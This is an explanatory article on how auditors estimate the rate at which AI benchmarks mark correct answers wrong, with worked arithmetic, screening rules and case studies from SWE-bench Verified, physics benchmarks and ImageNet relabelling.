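# Estimating how often correct AI answers are marked wrong by reviewing disagreements with the answer key

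## Answer keys, marks and the four possible outcomes

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most benchmarks store an answer for each question. A program compares the model's responses with the stored answers, and the share that match becomes the model's score. A correct response can be marked wrong because the stored answer is wrong or because the program rejects a right answer written in an unexpected way.

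To estimate how often correct answers are marked wrong, researchers who audit benchmarks rarely recheck every question. They usually collect the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree, send them to experts, and count how often the experts side with the model. What this count measures depends on which disagreements the auditors picked and how reliable the experts are. It leaves out any mistakes on questions where the model and the answer key agree.

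Marks lost in this way understate what a model can do, including on tests that inform decisions about deploying it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this use of tests under the company's own safety policy. The effect can be large. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check and repair Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions assembled by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the repaired version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was faulty.

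### How a benchmark marks a response

An item is one benchmark question or task, together with its answer key and the rule for marking it. The answer key, or key, is the stored answer. It may be a number, a letter, a sentence or, for programming tasks, a set of software tests.

The simplest marking rule is exact match, in which a program checks whether the final answer in the response is the same string of characters as the key. This is quick, cheap and gives the same result every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists brittleness as its weakness, since a valid answer fails if it is in a form the rule does not cover. Looser versions allow a numerical tolerance or try to determine whether two formulas are equal.

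Multiple choice avoids most of that trouble. The model picks one of the lettered options, and the program compares that letter with the one in the key. The key can still list the wrong letter, and an item can have two right options or none.

When a correct answer can take many forms, benchmarks often use a second language model to mark responses against the answer key or a list of criteria, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge also makes mistakes, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking its verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators.

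Programming benchmarks mostly use hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the best known of them, SWE-bench, works. Each item comes from an issue that programmers have already fixed in a public Python project. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it changes the code without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the changed code. Tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it check that the change solves the problem. Tests that passed both before and after the fix check that the change has not broken anything else. The response is marked correct only if every test passes.

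Whatever the grading rule, the benchmark marks each response right or wrong. An item is an agreement if the benchmark marks the model's response right, and a disagreement if it marks the response wrong. Disagreements therefore include cases where the model's answer is the same as the key's but written in different notation, and the grading program fails to match them.

### The mark and the truth

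A mark can be right or wrong about the response, which gives four outcomes.

| | The response is correct | The response is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked right (agreement)** | true pass | false pass |
| **Marked wrong (disagreement)** | false failure | true failure |

A false failure, called a false negative in medical testing, is a correct response marked wrong. A false pass is an incorrect response marked right. This can happen when the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, or when the test is too lenient. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, it found items whose tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass.

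The benchmark's own records show only the row an item falls in. To find the column, someone who knows the subject has to look at the item, and this expert review is called adjudication. For a disagreement, the adjudicator can reach four verdicts:

- The key is right and the model wrong. This is a true failure.
- The model is right and the key wrong. This is a false failure.
- Both are right, and the marker missed that the two answers are equivalent. This is also a false failure.
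- Neither is right. The model has earned its failure, though by luck, since the key that failed it is wrong too.

The case where both the key and the model's answer are wrong is easy to leave out of a summary. It counts as a key error but not as a false failure (a correct answer marked wrong), so key errors among the disagreements generally outnumber false failures.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics benchmarks. Physicists sorted rejected responses into three groups: model errors, grader errors (the question and key were sound and the response was correct, but the marker was wrong) and benchmark errors (the question or key was faulty). On four of the benchmarks, they reviewed 250 rejected items and attributed 143 to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. The 95 grader errors are false failures by definition.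 The labels don't show how many of the 143 benchmark errors are also false failures, because an item with a faulty question or key went in that group whether or not the model had answered it well. The paper reports, however, that in many cases the model had a correct solution where the key was wrong.

### Where false failures come from

A correct response can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, the item is defective, or the marker rejects an equivalent answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use much the same division in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*.

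*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong key from a set of primary-school word problems. Someone has 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and 86 candies, and the task is to find the number of bags of cookies. The answer, 14, is in the question, but the key is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. Such errors can spread because new benchmarks often reuse old items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports mistakes from older benchmarks reappearing in later ones, sometimes across many generated variants of the same item.

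A defective item is so ambiguous or underspecified that no single answer is right. Vendrow and colleagues found one that begins with ten stalls of 20 cows each, then has a farmer divide 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls", and asks how many cows are in eight of them. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty. The key can list only one of these, so a model that gives the other is marked wrong even though its reading is equally reasonable. Defective items don't fit the table of outcomes well because "correct" has no settled meaning for them, and auditors often remove or rewrite them instead of counting them.

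The physics audit includes a clear case of a marker rejecting an equivalent answer. One item was to find the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, where each ball weighs *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6). The key was √6*P*/18, which is the same fraction with its top and bottom multiplied by √6. The benchmark's program scores an answer by how far its written expression is from the key's, and it gave this response zero.

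The frequency of each source varies a good deal with the marking method. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, grader errors made up 40 of the 56 rejected items on one benchmark with a rule-based marker and 48 of 74 on another. On a third, whose marker could also use a language model as a judge, they made up 3 of 22. The Stanford AI Lab reviewed how one public leaderboard had marked the first 100 items of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. About 30 items were invalid, and 93% of those were grading problems, such as a marker accepting "4" but rejecting "$4.00".

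Hidden software tests serve as both answer key and marker, so the sources of error are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an item that asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmers chose and the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails at the import. The fault could be described as a wrong key, an overly strict marker, or a task description that omits a requirement, but the response is marked wrong in each case.

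Marking faults are often fixed alongside other changes, so a jump in score afterwards is weak evidence of how many false failures there were. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research by computer, and later scored 95%. The faults included ambiguous tasks and a marker that rejected "96.12" because the key was "96.124991…". But the model also ran in different supporting software the second time. The benchmark's own leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, attributes much of the improvement to that software, and also reports that "a few grading errors" were corrected by hand.

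### Why auditors review the disagreements

The first reason is the amount of work involved. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and checking a key properly takes someone who knows the subject. Truong and colleagues point out that faults in the marking take even more work to find, because the reviewer must read the model's responses as well as the question and the key. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench items, regardless of which ones models had failed, with three separate reviews of each.

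Reviewing only the answers marked wrong reduces the work for experts. Ansari and colleagues did this on four of their benchmarks for that reason, which left 250 of 502 items to review. Those 250 still took 446 reviews, plus a third opinion wherever two reviewers disagreed. This approach requires a mark for every item. The evaluation service for the CritPt benchmark returned only a total score, so the team could not tell which answers had been marked wrong and had to review every question it could find a specialist for.

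Wrong keys are also more common among the disagreements than in the test as a whole. If an item's key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will be marked wrong, whereas an item with a correct key is no longer one that every model fails once a single model gets it right. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for image-recognition programs, using a complete relabelling by people as the truth. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one ordinary program was marked wrong on, and 61% of those that all 66 programs in a panel were marked wrong on. The percentages may differ for written questions, but wrong keys should still be more common among the disagreements, for the same reason.

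Auditors have used the same idea at very different scales. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models on statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions, checked by hand only the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school paper. OpenAI reviewed part of SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned 500-item version of SWE-bench. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 items that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate should not be applied to all 500 items, because the 138 were picked for the model's difficulty with them. Vendrow and colleagues used a broader criterion and inspected every item on which at least one of several models was marked wrong. They still call their error counts a lower bound, because every model may give the same answer as a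 faulty key.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented benchmark of 2,000 items. For simplicity, it assumes that every item has exactly one right answer and that the marker always recognises it, so every false failure comes from a wrong key. A model's answers agree with the key on 1,700 items and disagree on 300.

The key is right and the model is wrong on 180 of the 300 disagreements. The model is right and the key is wrong on 90, which are the false failures. Both are wrong on the remaining 30, where they give different answers. Of the 1,700 agreements, 34 are false passes, items on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

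| | Response correct | Response incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked right** | 1,666 | 34 | 1,700 |
| **Marked wrong** | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| **Total** | 1,756 | 244 | 2,000 |

The 210 true failures are the 180 items with a right key plus the 30 on which both answers are wrong. The benchmark reports the share of responses marked right:

observed accuracy = 1,700 / 2,000 = 85.0%

The model's true accuracy is the share of responses that are correct. To get it, take away the 34 marks the model did not deserve and add the 90 it should have had:

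true accuracy = (1,700 − 34 + 90) / 2,000 = 1,756 / 2,000 = 87.8%

So this model's benchmark score is 2.8 percentage points too low. It would be lower without the false passes, which offset some of the false failures.

A real auditor starts with only two of the numbers in the table, the 1,700 agreements and the 300 disagreements. Judging all 300 disagreements correctly would reveal the 90 and the 210, but not the 34 among the agreements.

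## Three rates that are all called the false-failure rate

Auditors can divide the 90 false failures in the invented benchmark by three different totals, and any of the results might be called the false-failure rate.

| Rate | False failures divided by | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False share of failures | all responses marked wrong | 90 / 300 = 30% |
| Benchmark-wide false-failure rate | all items | 90 / 2,000 = 4.5% |
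| False-failure rate among correct answers | all truly correct responses | 90 / 1,756 = 5.1% |

The false share of failures is the chance that a response marked wrong is correct. The benchmark-wide rate is the number of percentage points by which false failures lower the score. The rate among correct answers is the chance that a correct response is marked wrong, which medical statisticians call the false-negative rate.

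The 4.5% and the 5.1% are close only because this model is right on most items. If a weaker model gave 200 correct responses on the same benchmark and the marker rejected 90 of them, the benchmark-wide rate would still be 4.5%, but the marker would have rejected 45% of the model's correct answers.

Published error rates have many different denominators. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 33 studies and benchmarks on whether software tests can distinguish good code repairs from bad ones. It does not combine the error rates into one figure, because each rate applies only to the set of repairs it came from.

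### What a review of the disagreements can settle

Write N for the number of items, D for the disagreements, F for the false failures and P for the false passes.

false share of failures = F / D

benchmark-wide false-failure rate = F / N

false-failure rate among correct answers = F / (N − D − P + F)

The benchmark's records give N and D, and a full review of the disagreements gives F. These numbers are enough to compute the false share of failures and the benchmark-wide rate. If the experts review only a random sample of the disagreements, they can still estimate both rates with a margin of error. Statisticians call these rates identified, meaning that this kind of data can determine their values. The rate among correct answers is not identified, because it depends on P, and the false passes are all among the agreements, which the experts do not review.

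An auditor who assumes there are no false passes gets 90 / 1,790, or 5.03%. This is a lower bound, since any false pass would make the denominator smaller. The review gives no useful upper bound, because if all 1,700 agreements were false passes, the 90 false failures would be the model's only correct answers and the rate would be 100%.

Zero is a poor guess for the number of false passes on some benchmarks. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 19.78% of the code changes that had passed the original tests. If a fifth of the 1,700 agreements in the invented benchmark were false passes, the false-failure rate among correct answers would be 90 / 1,450, or 6.2%, which isn't far from the 5.03% with no false passes. The model's true accuracy would change much more, from 89.5% to 72.5%. So an auditor who knows nothing about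 the agreements can still roughly estimate how often correct answers fail, at least for a strong model, but can't correct the model's score.

### A wrong key does not make the model right

All three rates count correct responses, but it is easy to count wrong keys instead. In the invented benchmark, the key is wrong on 120 of the 300 disagreements, and the model is also wrong on 30 of those 120. The key is therefore wrong in 40% of the failures, but the model is right in only 30%.

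The gap is sometimes small. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave another. The researchers settled 63 of these. The key was wrong on all 63, and the models' answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given.

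The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues has an example of each kind. One item asks for the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but the key is −√2. Whoever wrote the key used the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line. The model answered 2 − √2, which is correct, so this is a false failure. Another item lists four statements about a model of magnetism and asks which are true. The key was a and c, the model chose a and b, and the experts settled on a, b and c after adding missing assumptions to the question. The key was wrong, but the model's answer didn't match the corrected one either. The model answered correctly when given the repaired question.

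Defective items make the count depend on a choice of definition. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of multiple-choice medical questions in which an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, acted as the reviewer. Twelve models had all missed 107 of the questions, and the reviewer found fault with 65 of those:

- 18 had a wrong key and 1 had an outdated one.
- 22 had a correct key but also another answer that was just as defensible.
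- 24 were ambiguous or flawed.

The rate is 18% of the 107 if only wrong and outdated keys count, and 61% if every fault counts. Neither figure measures how often the models were right. The audit's closest evidence on that comes from the 94 unsolved questions on which at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key. The reviewer found fault with 59 of these, and on 45 of the 59 its own answer matched the models'. No clinician had checked these verdicts, and an AI reviewer may share the other models' mistakes.

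### The 138 items from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 items that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Latent Space's interview with two members of the OpenAI team, reports that the tests were too narrow on 49 of these 82 items, accepting only one way of writing the solution, and too wide on 26, checking for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI's percentages imply that the other 7 had different faults.

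82 / 138 = 59.4% of the reviewed items

82 / 500 = 16.4% of the benchmark

The engineers did not review the other 362 items, so 16.4% is a minimum for the share of the benchmark that is flawed. It is closer to a maximum for o3's false failures, because if o3 solved the 362 consistently, nearly all its failures were on the 138, and a correct solution can fail only on a flawed item. Another model may fail some of the 362, and the audit provides no information about those failures.

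Even for o3, the 82 are flawed items, not correct responses. OpenAI's summary describes them as having tests that reject correct solutions, and the body of the article describes them more loosely, as having serious problems in the tests or the problem description. Neither gives how many of o3's solutions were correct. The reviewers could probably have checked, since Olivia Watkins of OpenAI told Latent Space that she believed they could see the models' solutions.

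Models also sometimes pass flawed items. OpenAI found that its later model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the team considered almost impossible, and suspected that the model had seen the solutions in training. If those 31 are all among the 82, the flaws made GPT-5.2 fail at most 51 items, or 10.2% of the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Mythos later scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 items in all and must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

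An earlier audit of the same benchmark reported a much lower error rate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved, reviewed 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They applied that rate to all the unsolved items and estimated that about 6% of the whole benchmark was invalid, or 10% if items that only one or two systems had solved were equally faulty. They concluded that the error rate was "relatively low". Some of the difference from 59.4% is real, because the two teams chose different items and judged them differently, but a good part of it comes from dividing by all 500 items in the benchmark instead of 138.

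Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026) came closer to counting false failures, because they retested the responses themselves. Two AI judges read all 500 items and flagged 117, or 23%, for tests that demanded details the description left open. Aggarwal and Hu then collected 2,186 solutions from 30 leading systems. Each solution had failed on a flagged item without breaking anything else in the software. A model loosened the disputed requirements, and 1,331 of the solutions passed the new tests.

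If all 1,331 were correct, the same result could appear as any of these figures:

- 61% of the solutions they retested
- roughly 35% of all the failures by the 30 systems, using the average pass rates in the paper
- 8.9% of all 15,000 responses, which is the benchmark-wide false-failure rate

Aggarwal and Hu call the resulting score gains an upper bound, because a looser test can also pass a wrong solution. As a check, they forced the model to loosen tests that both judges had considered fair, and 29% of the failed solutions on those items then passed.

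### The physics re-grading

For four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the items that one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, failed on every attempt. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Items | Rejected | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
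| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **502** | **250** | **143** | **95** | **12** |

*Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) summed this up as "Only 12 were genuine physics errors by the model." But the model may also have been wrong in some of the 143 cases attributed to benchmark errors.

The counts therefore give a range for each rate. The false share of failures is between 38% (95 / 250) and 95% (238 / 250), and the benchmark-wide rate is between 19% and 47%. The false share on PHYBench has a fairly narrow range, from 71% to 95%, because most of its rejections were grader errors. On HLE-Physics it could be anywhere from 4% to 92%.

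On the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the experts reviewed items regardless of the model's answers. Of the items they reviewed, they found faults in 21 of 56 on CritPt (37.5%) and 30 of 50 on CMT-Benchmark (60%). These rates don't depend on how the model did. One chart in the paper combines these results with the rejected items from the other four benchmarks, for a total of 308 "errors", 63% of them benchmark errors. That percentage mixes two denominators, items reviewed and items rejected, so the total of 250 excludes both benchmarks.

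### Failing once and failing every time

A model can answer the same question differently each time it runs, so the auditor needs a rule for counting failures. An attempt-level count treats every run as a separate response. An item-level count gives each item one result, and the auditor has to decide whether the model fails an item when it fails on at least one run, most runs or every run.

The choice can change the false share of failures a lot. Suppose a model runs ten times on each of two items. The first item has a wrong key, so the model fails all ten times even though it always gives the right answer. The second has a correct key, and the model gives a wrong answer once.

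| What counts as a failure | Failures | False failures | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each failed attempt | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Each item failed at least once | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Each item failed every time | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The size of a failure count also depends on the unit. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, running each prompt several times. The same wrong answers can be counted as 5,552 runs, as 1,492 pairs of a prompt and a model that failed it at least once, or as 385 prompts that at least one model got wrong. The 385 prompts are 71% of all the prompts, while the 1,492 pairs are 15% of the possible pairs.

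Both large audits depend on rules of this kind. OpenAI doesn't say how many successes out of 64 counted as solving an item consistently. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each item on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, stopping at the first one marked right. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, they gave it one attempt per item. The 250 rejected items therefore include some that the model failed five times and some that it failed once.

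Requiring five failures removes most occasional slips, which are the model's own errors, and so tends to raise the false share. A separate set of four attempts per item on HLE-Physics gives an idea of how many failures this leaves out. About 426 of the 808 attempts failed, 356 of them on the 89 items that the model failed all four times. A review of only those items would miss the other 70 failures, about one in six, which were on items the model also got right at least once.

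### What happens to the score when items are dropped

Ansari and colleagues excluded the items with benchmark errors from the four benchmarks where they reviewed only rejections. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 48 items and excluded three. GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose on all six benchmarks. Each score is an average over four attempts, except the original CritPt score, which is over five. The last column is each score multiplied by the number of items.

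| Benchmark | Items | Score | Answers marked right, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.7 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

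On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics the model gained more than 50 accepted answers, mostly because a better marker recognised them. On HLE-Physics it lost about four accepted answers, but its score still rose 31 points, entirely because the team shrank the denominator by removing 86 items that the model had failed. With those items restored, the score would be 45% if the model was wrong on all 86 and 88% if it was right on all 86.

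The invented benchmark shows why excluding items found to have wrong keys tends to inflate a model's score. Correcting the 120 wrong keys among the disagreements gives a score of 1,790 / 2,000, or 89.5%. Deleting those 120 items instead gives 1,700 / 1,880, or 90.4%, because it also removes the 30 items that both the key and the model got wrong. The model's true accuracy on the remaining 1,880 items is 88.6%. Both scores are too high, partly because they still count the 34 false passes as correct.

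For CritPt, the team had no access to the official keys, so the experts worked out their own. With these keys and the original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 items they examined, and the repairs and exclusions then added only about five points. Most of the rise from 32.3% comes from the change in keys and marking, and some may come from leaving out the 14 items that had no reviewer.

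### From blameless failures to a higher score

Audits like these invite the inference that, since most of the reviewed failures were not the model's fault, its true score must be much higher. The arithmetic behind it is:

true accuracy = observed accuracy + (share marked wrong × false share of failures) − (false passes / items)

For the inference to hold, the experts' verdicts must be right, and so must five other premises.

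| Premise | SWE-bench Verified audit | Physics re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewed failures represent all the failures behind the score. | Mostly true for o3, unknown for other models | Partly true, since two of the reviews left out items the model passed within five attempts |
| When the model was not at fault, its response was correct. | Not established, since the verdicts are on items | True of the 95 grader errors, unknown for the 143 benchmark errors |
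| Failures are common enough for the correction to be large. | True, with flaws in 16.4% of all items | True, with half of the 502 items rejected |
| False passes are too few to cancel the gain. | Not examined | Checked only on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark |
| The old and new scores cover the same items. | No corrected score | Nearly true on CMT-Benchmark, not on the others |

The SWE-bench Verified audit supports the claim that a good part of o3's remaining failures are weak evidence about its ability, but it isn't enough to calculate a corrected score. When Latent Space asked for the highest score a model could fairly reach, Watkins said it was "really hard to say".

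The physics evidence is stronger and varies by benchmark. On PHYBench, the marker accepted an answer to 44 of the 100 items within five attempts, and the experts found that the model had correctly answered 40 more whose questions and keys were sound. The total is 84, minus any false passes among the 44, without assuming anything about the defective items. The same calculation raises the PRISM-Physics score after one attempt from 26 to 74. It raises the HLE-Physics score only from 104 to 108 out of 202, so the case for a much higher score there depends on how the model answered the 86 faulty items. CMT-Benchmark offers the best comparison of whole scores, because the experts checked every key, kept 49 of the 50 items and used the same marker before and after their corrections. However, they repaired 29 of those items, in some cases by adding assumptions that the model lacked the first time.

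## How the rule for choosing disagreements changes the rate found

An auditor has to decide which models' disagreements with the answer key to review. Some audits use the items that a single model failed, while others run several models and choose items by how the group did. This selection rule is called a screen, and the items it selects are called flagged items. Two audits of the same benchmark can report very different error rates just because one used a stricter screen.

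Flag precision is the share of flagged items that reviewers confirm as errors. Coverage is the share of all the benchmark's errors that the screen flags. Stricter screens usually have higher precision and lower coverage.

### Four screens in use

- **One model fails.** OpenAI used this rule for its 138 SWE-bench Verified items, and Ansari and colleagues used it for four of their physics benchmarks.
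- **At least one of several models fails.** This is the rule behind the "platinum" benchmarks, cleaned versions of older tests made by Vendrow and colleagues.
- **Most models choose the same answer, and it isn't the key's.** Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, applied this rule to eight cybersecurity benchmarks.
- **All models fail.** Brand and Denain used it in their SWE-bench Verified review for the research group Epoch AI.

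The any-failure rule flags the most items. Vendrow and colleagues chose it because they expected models to disagree with the key when the key was wrong, and with each other when the question was badly written. They used it on 14 of their 15 benchmarks. On the other, a set of questions about pictures called VQA v2.0, they relabelled every item because the original has ten people's answers instead of a single key.

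On those 14 benchmarks, they found faults in 336 of 3,062 questions. Only 26 had a wrong key, and the other 310 were badly written. The same-answer rule would miss any badly written question on which the models give different answers, so it is better suited to finding wrong keys than badly written questions.

The any-failure rule also makes reviewers read many genuine model errors. Benchmark faults accounted for 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, but only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions.

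The same-answer rule assumes that models making unrelated mistakes would tend to choose different wrong options, so a shared answer suggests that the key is wrong. The rule adds nothing on a yes/no question, where all the models that disagree with the key give the same answer. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 48,662 questions and flagged the 1,140 on which at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same non-key answer. The models were unanimous on only 84 of these, so requiring full agreement would have removed 93% of the flags.

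### Why flagged items have more wrong keys

Guo uses a short formula for the share of wrong keys among flagged items. Suppose a benchmark has N items and a share π of them have wrong keys, which makes πN wrong keys. A screen flags a share f of all items, or fN items. It catches a share c of the wrong keys, or cπN of them. The share of flagged items with a wrong key, θ, is then:

θ = cπN / fN = πc / f

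In the invented benchmark of 2,000 items, 154 keys are wrong, 120 among the model's 300 disagreements and 34 among the agreements. So π = 154 / 2,000 = 7.7%, c = 120 / 154 = 77.9%, and f = 300 / 2,000 = 15%.

θ = 7.7% × 77.9% / 15% = 40%

This matches the direct count of 120 wrong keys in 300 disagreements. Wrong keys are more common among the flagged items than in the whole benchmark whenever the screen catches a larger share of the wrong keys than of all items (c > f).

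The formula can be turned around to give the error rate of the whole benchmark:

π = θf / c

Reviewing the flagged items gives θ, the share of them that are flawed, and the benchmark's records give f, the share of all items that were flagged. We can't calculate c, the share of flawed items that the screen caught, without knowing how many of the unreviewed items have wrong keys. In OpenAI's audit, θf is 16.4%, the share of SWE-bench Verified found to be flawed. If the screen caught only half of the flawed items, the overall rate would be 32.8%.

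### Precision and coverage on ImageNet

Guo could measure coverage because people have relabelled the whole ImageNet set twice. The study used 103 image-recognition programs and built its main screens from 66 of them. It counted a label as wrong if the named object was not in the picture. The coverage figures below come from applying the formula to Guo's counts.

| Screen | Share of images flagged | Flagged images with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels caught |
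|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| One program (ResNet-50) fails | 23.5% | 28% | 59% |
| At least 40 of 66 fail | 14.6% | 38% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11.5% | 42% | 44% |
| All 66 fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

The strictest screen left 1,892 images. Most of them had wrong labels, but they accounted for just over a fifth of the wrong labels in the full set. An auditor with little time would do well to start with these images, but could not use them to estimate how many labels are wrong overall.

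These percentages depend on which relabelling is treated as correct. On 14% of images, the two relabellings differ on whether the original label is right. Under the second, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, compared with 69% of labels on the images that all 66 programs failed. Under both relabellings, wrong labels are far more common among the images chosen by the strictest screen than among all images.

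Only 11% of the images that all 66 programs failed are simply hard, meaning that they show a single, correctly labelled object. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a program may have named a different one.

### A panel's failures and one model's failures

The rate of wrong labels among items that a whole panel fails does not apply to all of one model's failures. ResNet-50 was one of the 66 programs, so every image that all 66 failed is one of its failures. If an auditor reviewed only those images, found that 61% have wrong labels, and applied that rate to all 11,518 of ResNet-50's failures with a settled relabelling, the estimate would be about 7,000 wrong labels, more than the 5,410 in the entire set. The real number is about 3,200, because only 21% of the failures that at least one other program avoided have wrong labels.

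The same-answer rule in the cybersecurity audit required only half of the models to agree, so a given model may have chosen the key's answer on a flagged question. If the key is wrong, that model has a false pass rather than a false failure.

The any-failure rule is the most useful for estimating how often a model's correct answers are marked wrong, because it flags every failure of every model in the panel. An auditor can pick out one model's failures from the reviewed items and count how many of those answers were correct. A model outside the panel may fail items that nobody reviewed.

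The rate for one model may not apply to another either. Among the 66 programs, the share of a program's failures that were on wrongly labelled images ranged from 18% for AlexNet, the least accurate, to 42% for the most accurate. The most accurate program had a higher share because it made far fewer mistakes on correctly labelled images. AlexNet failed on 43.5% of all images and the most accurate program on 11.6%, so failures on wrongly labelled images made up about 8% of all images for AlexNet and 5% for the most accurate program.

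### How quickly the share of wrong labels grows

Guo found a fairly regular trade-off between precision and coverage on ImageNet. Each time a stricter screen halved the share of images flagged, the share of flagged images with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.39. The factor was 1.34 when Guo made the screen stricter by requiring more programs to fail, and 1.49 when Guo required one program to fail on more randomly cropped views of the same image.

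The curve is a power law, in which coverage depends on the share of images flagged:

c = A × f^β

θ = πA × f^(β − 1)

Here A and β are constants fitted to the data. If β were 1, a stricter screen would drop wrong and correct labels at the same rate, and precision would not change. If β were 0, a stricter screen would never drop a wrong label, and precision would double each time the share of images flagged was halved. Guo estimated β at 0.53 across 462 screens. Halving the share of images flagged therefore multiplies precision by 2^0.47, or 1.39, and coverage by 2^−0.53, or 0.69. An auditor who halves the reviewing work this way finds about 31% fewer errors.

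Going from ResNet-50 alone to all 66 programs reduces the share of flagged images by about 2.65 halvings. Multiplying the starting rate of 27.6% by 1.34 for each halving gives about 60%, close to the 61% that Guo measured.

Guo then tested the curve on screens built from 36 other models, including 22 that matched images to written descriptions and 14 that were first trained on very large image collections. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for each group. Two simpler predictions, that the screen changes nothing and that it catches every wrong label, were each off by at least 29 points on average. This is good evidence that the curve applies to new models, but Guo tested it on the same images used to fit it.

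Other tests gave mixed results. Some applied the selection rules of published benchmarks to ImageNet's images, and others used a new set of images called ImageNet-V2.

| Screen | Images flagged | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
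| ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The prediction was far off for ImageNet-A because its rule lets the program choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. This prevents many mistakes, so the rule flags few images and looks strict. But the restriction seems to prevent mistakes about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled images, so it does little to raise the share of wrong labels among the flagged images. When Guo allowed all 1,000 categories, the same rule flagged 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, within 4 points of the prediction.

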